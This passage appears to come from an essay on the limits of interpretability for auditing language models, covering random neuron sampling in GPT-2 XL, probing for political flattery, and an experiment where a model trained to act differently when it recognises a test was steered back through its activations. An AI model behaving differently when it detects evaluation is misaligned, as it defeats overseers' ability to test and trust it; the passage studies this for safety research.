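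An incomplete internal examination has the same weakness. If researchers examined 3,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons at random and found none that contributed to a dangerous behaviour, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on their share, so about 300 such neurons could still exist. Even labelling every neuron would not show what the neurons do in combination.

Casper and colleagues' example about political flattery has a similar gap. A classifier may fail to detect a user's politics in the activations because the information is absent or because the classifier is too simple, as the difference in means sometimes is.

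Internal methods can still make tests more informative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. They could check that the method worked because they had trained the model and knew what it would do outside the test. Testers who suppressed a commercial model's internal signal that it was being tested might see no change. This could mean either that the model had behaved naturally all along or that it was also recognising the test in some other way.
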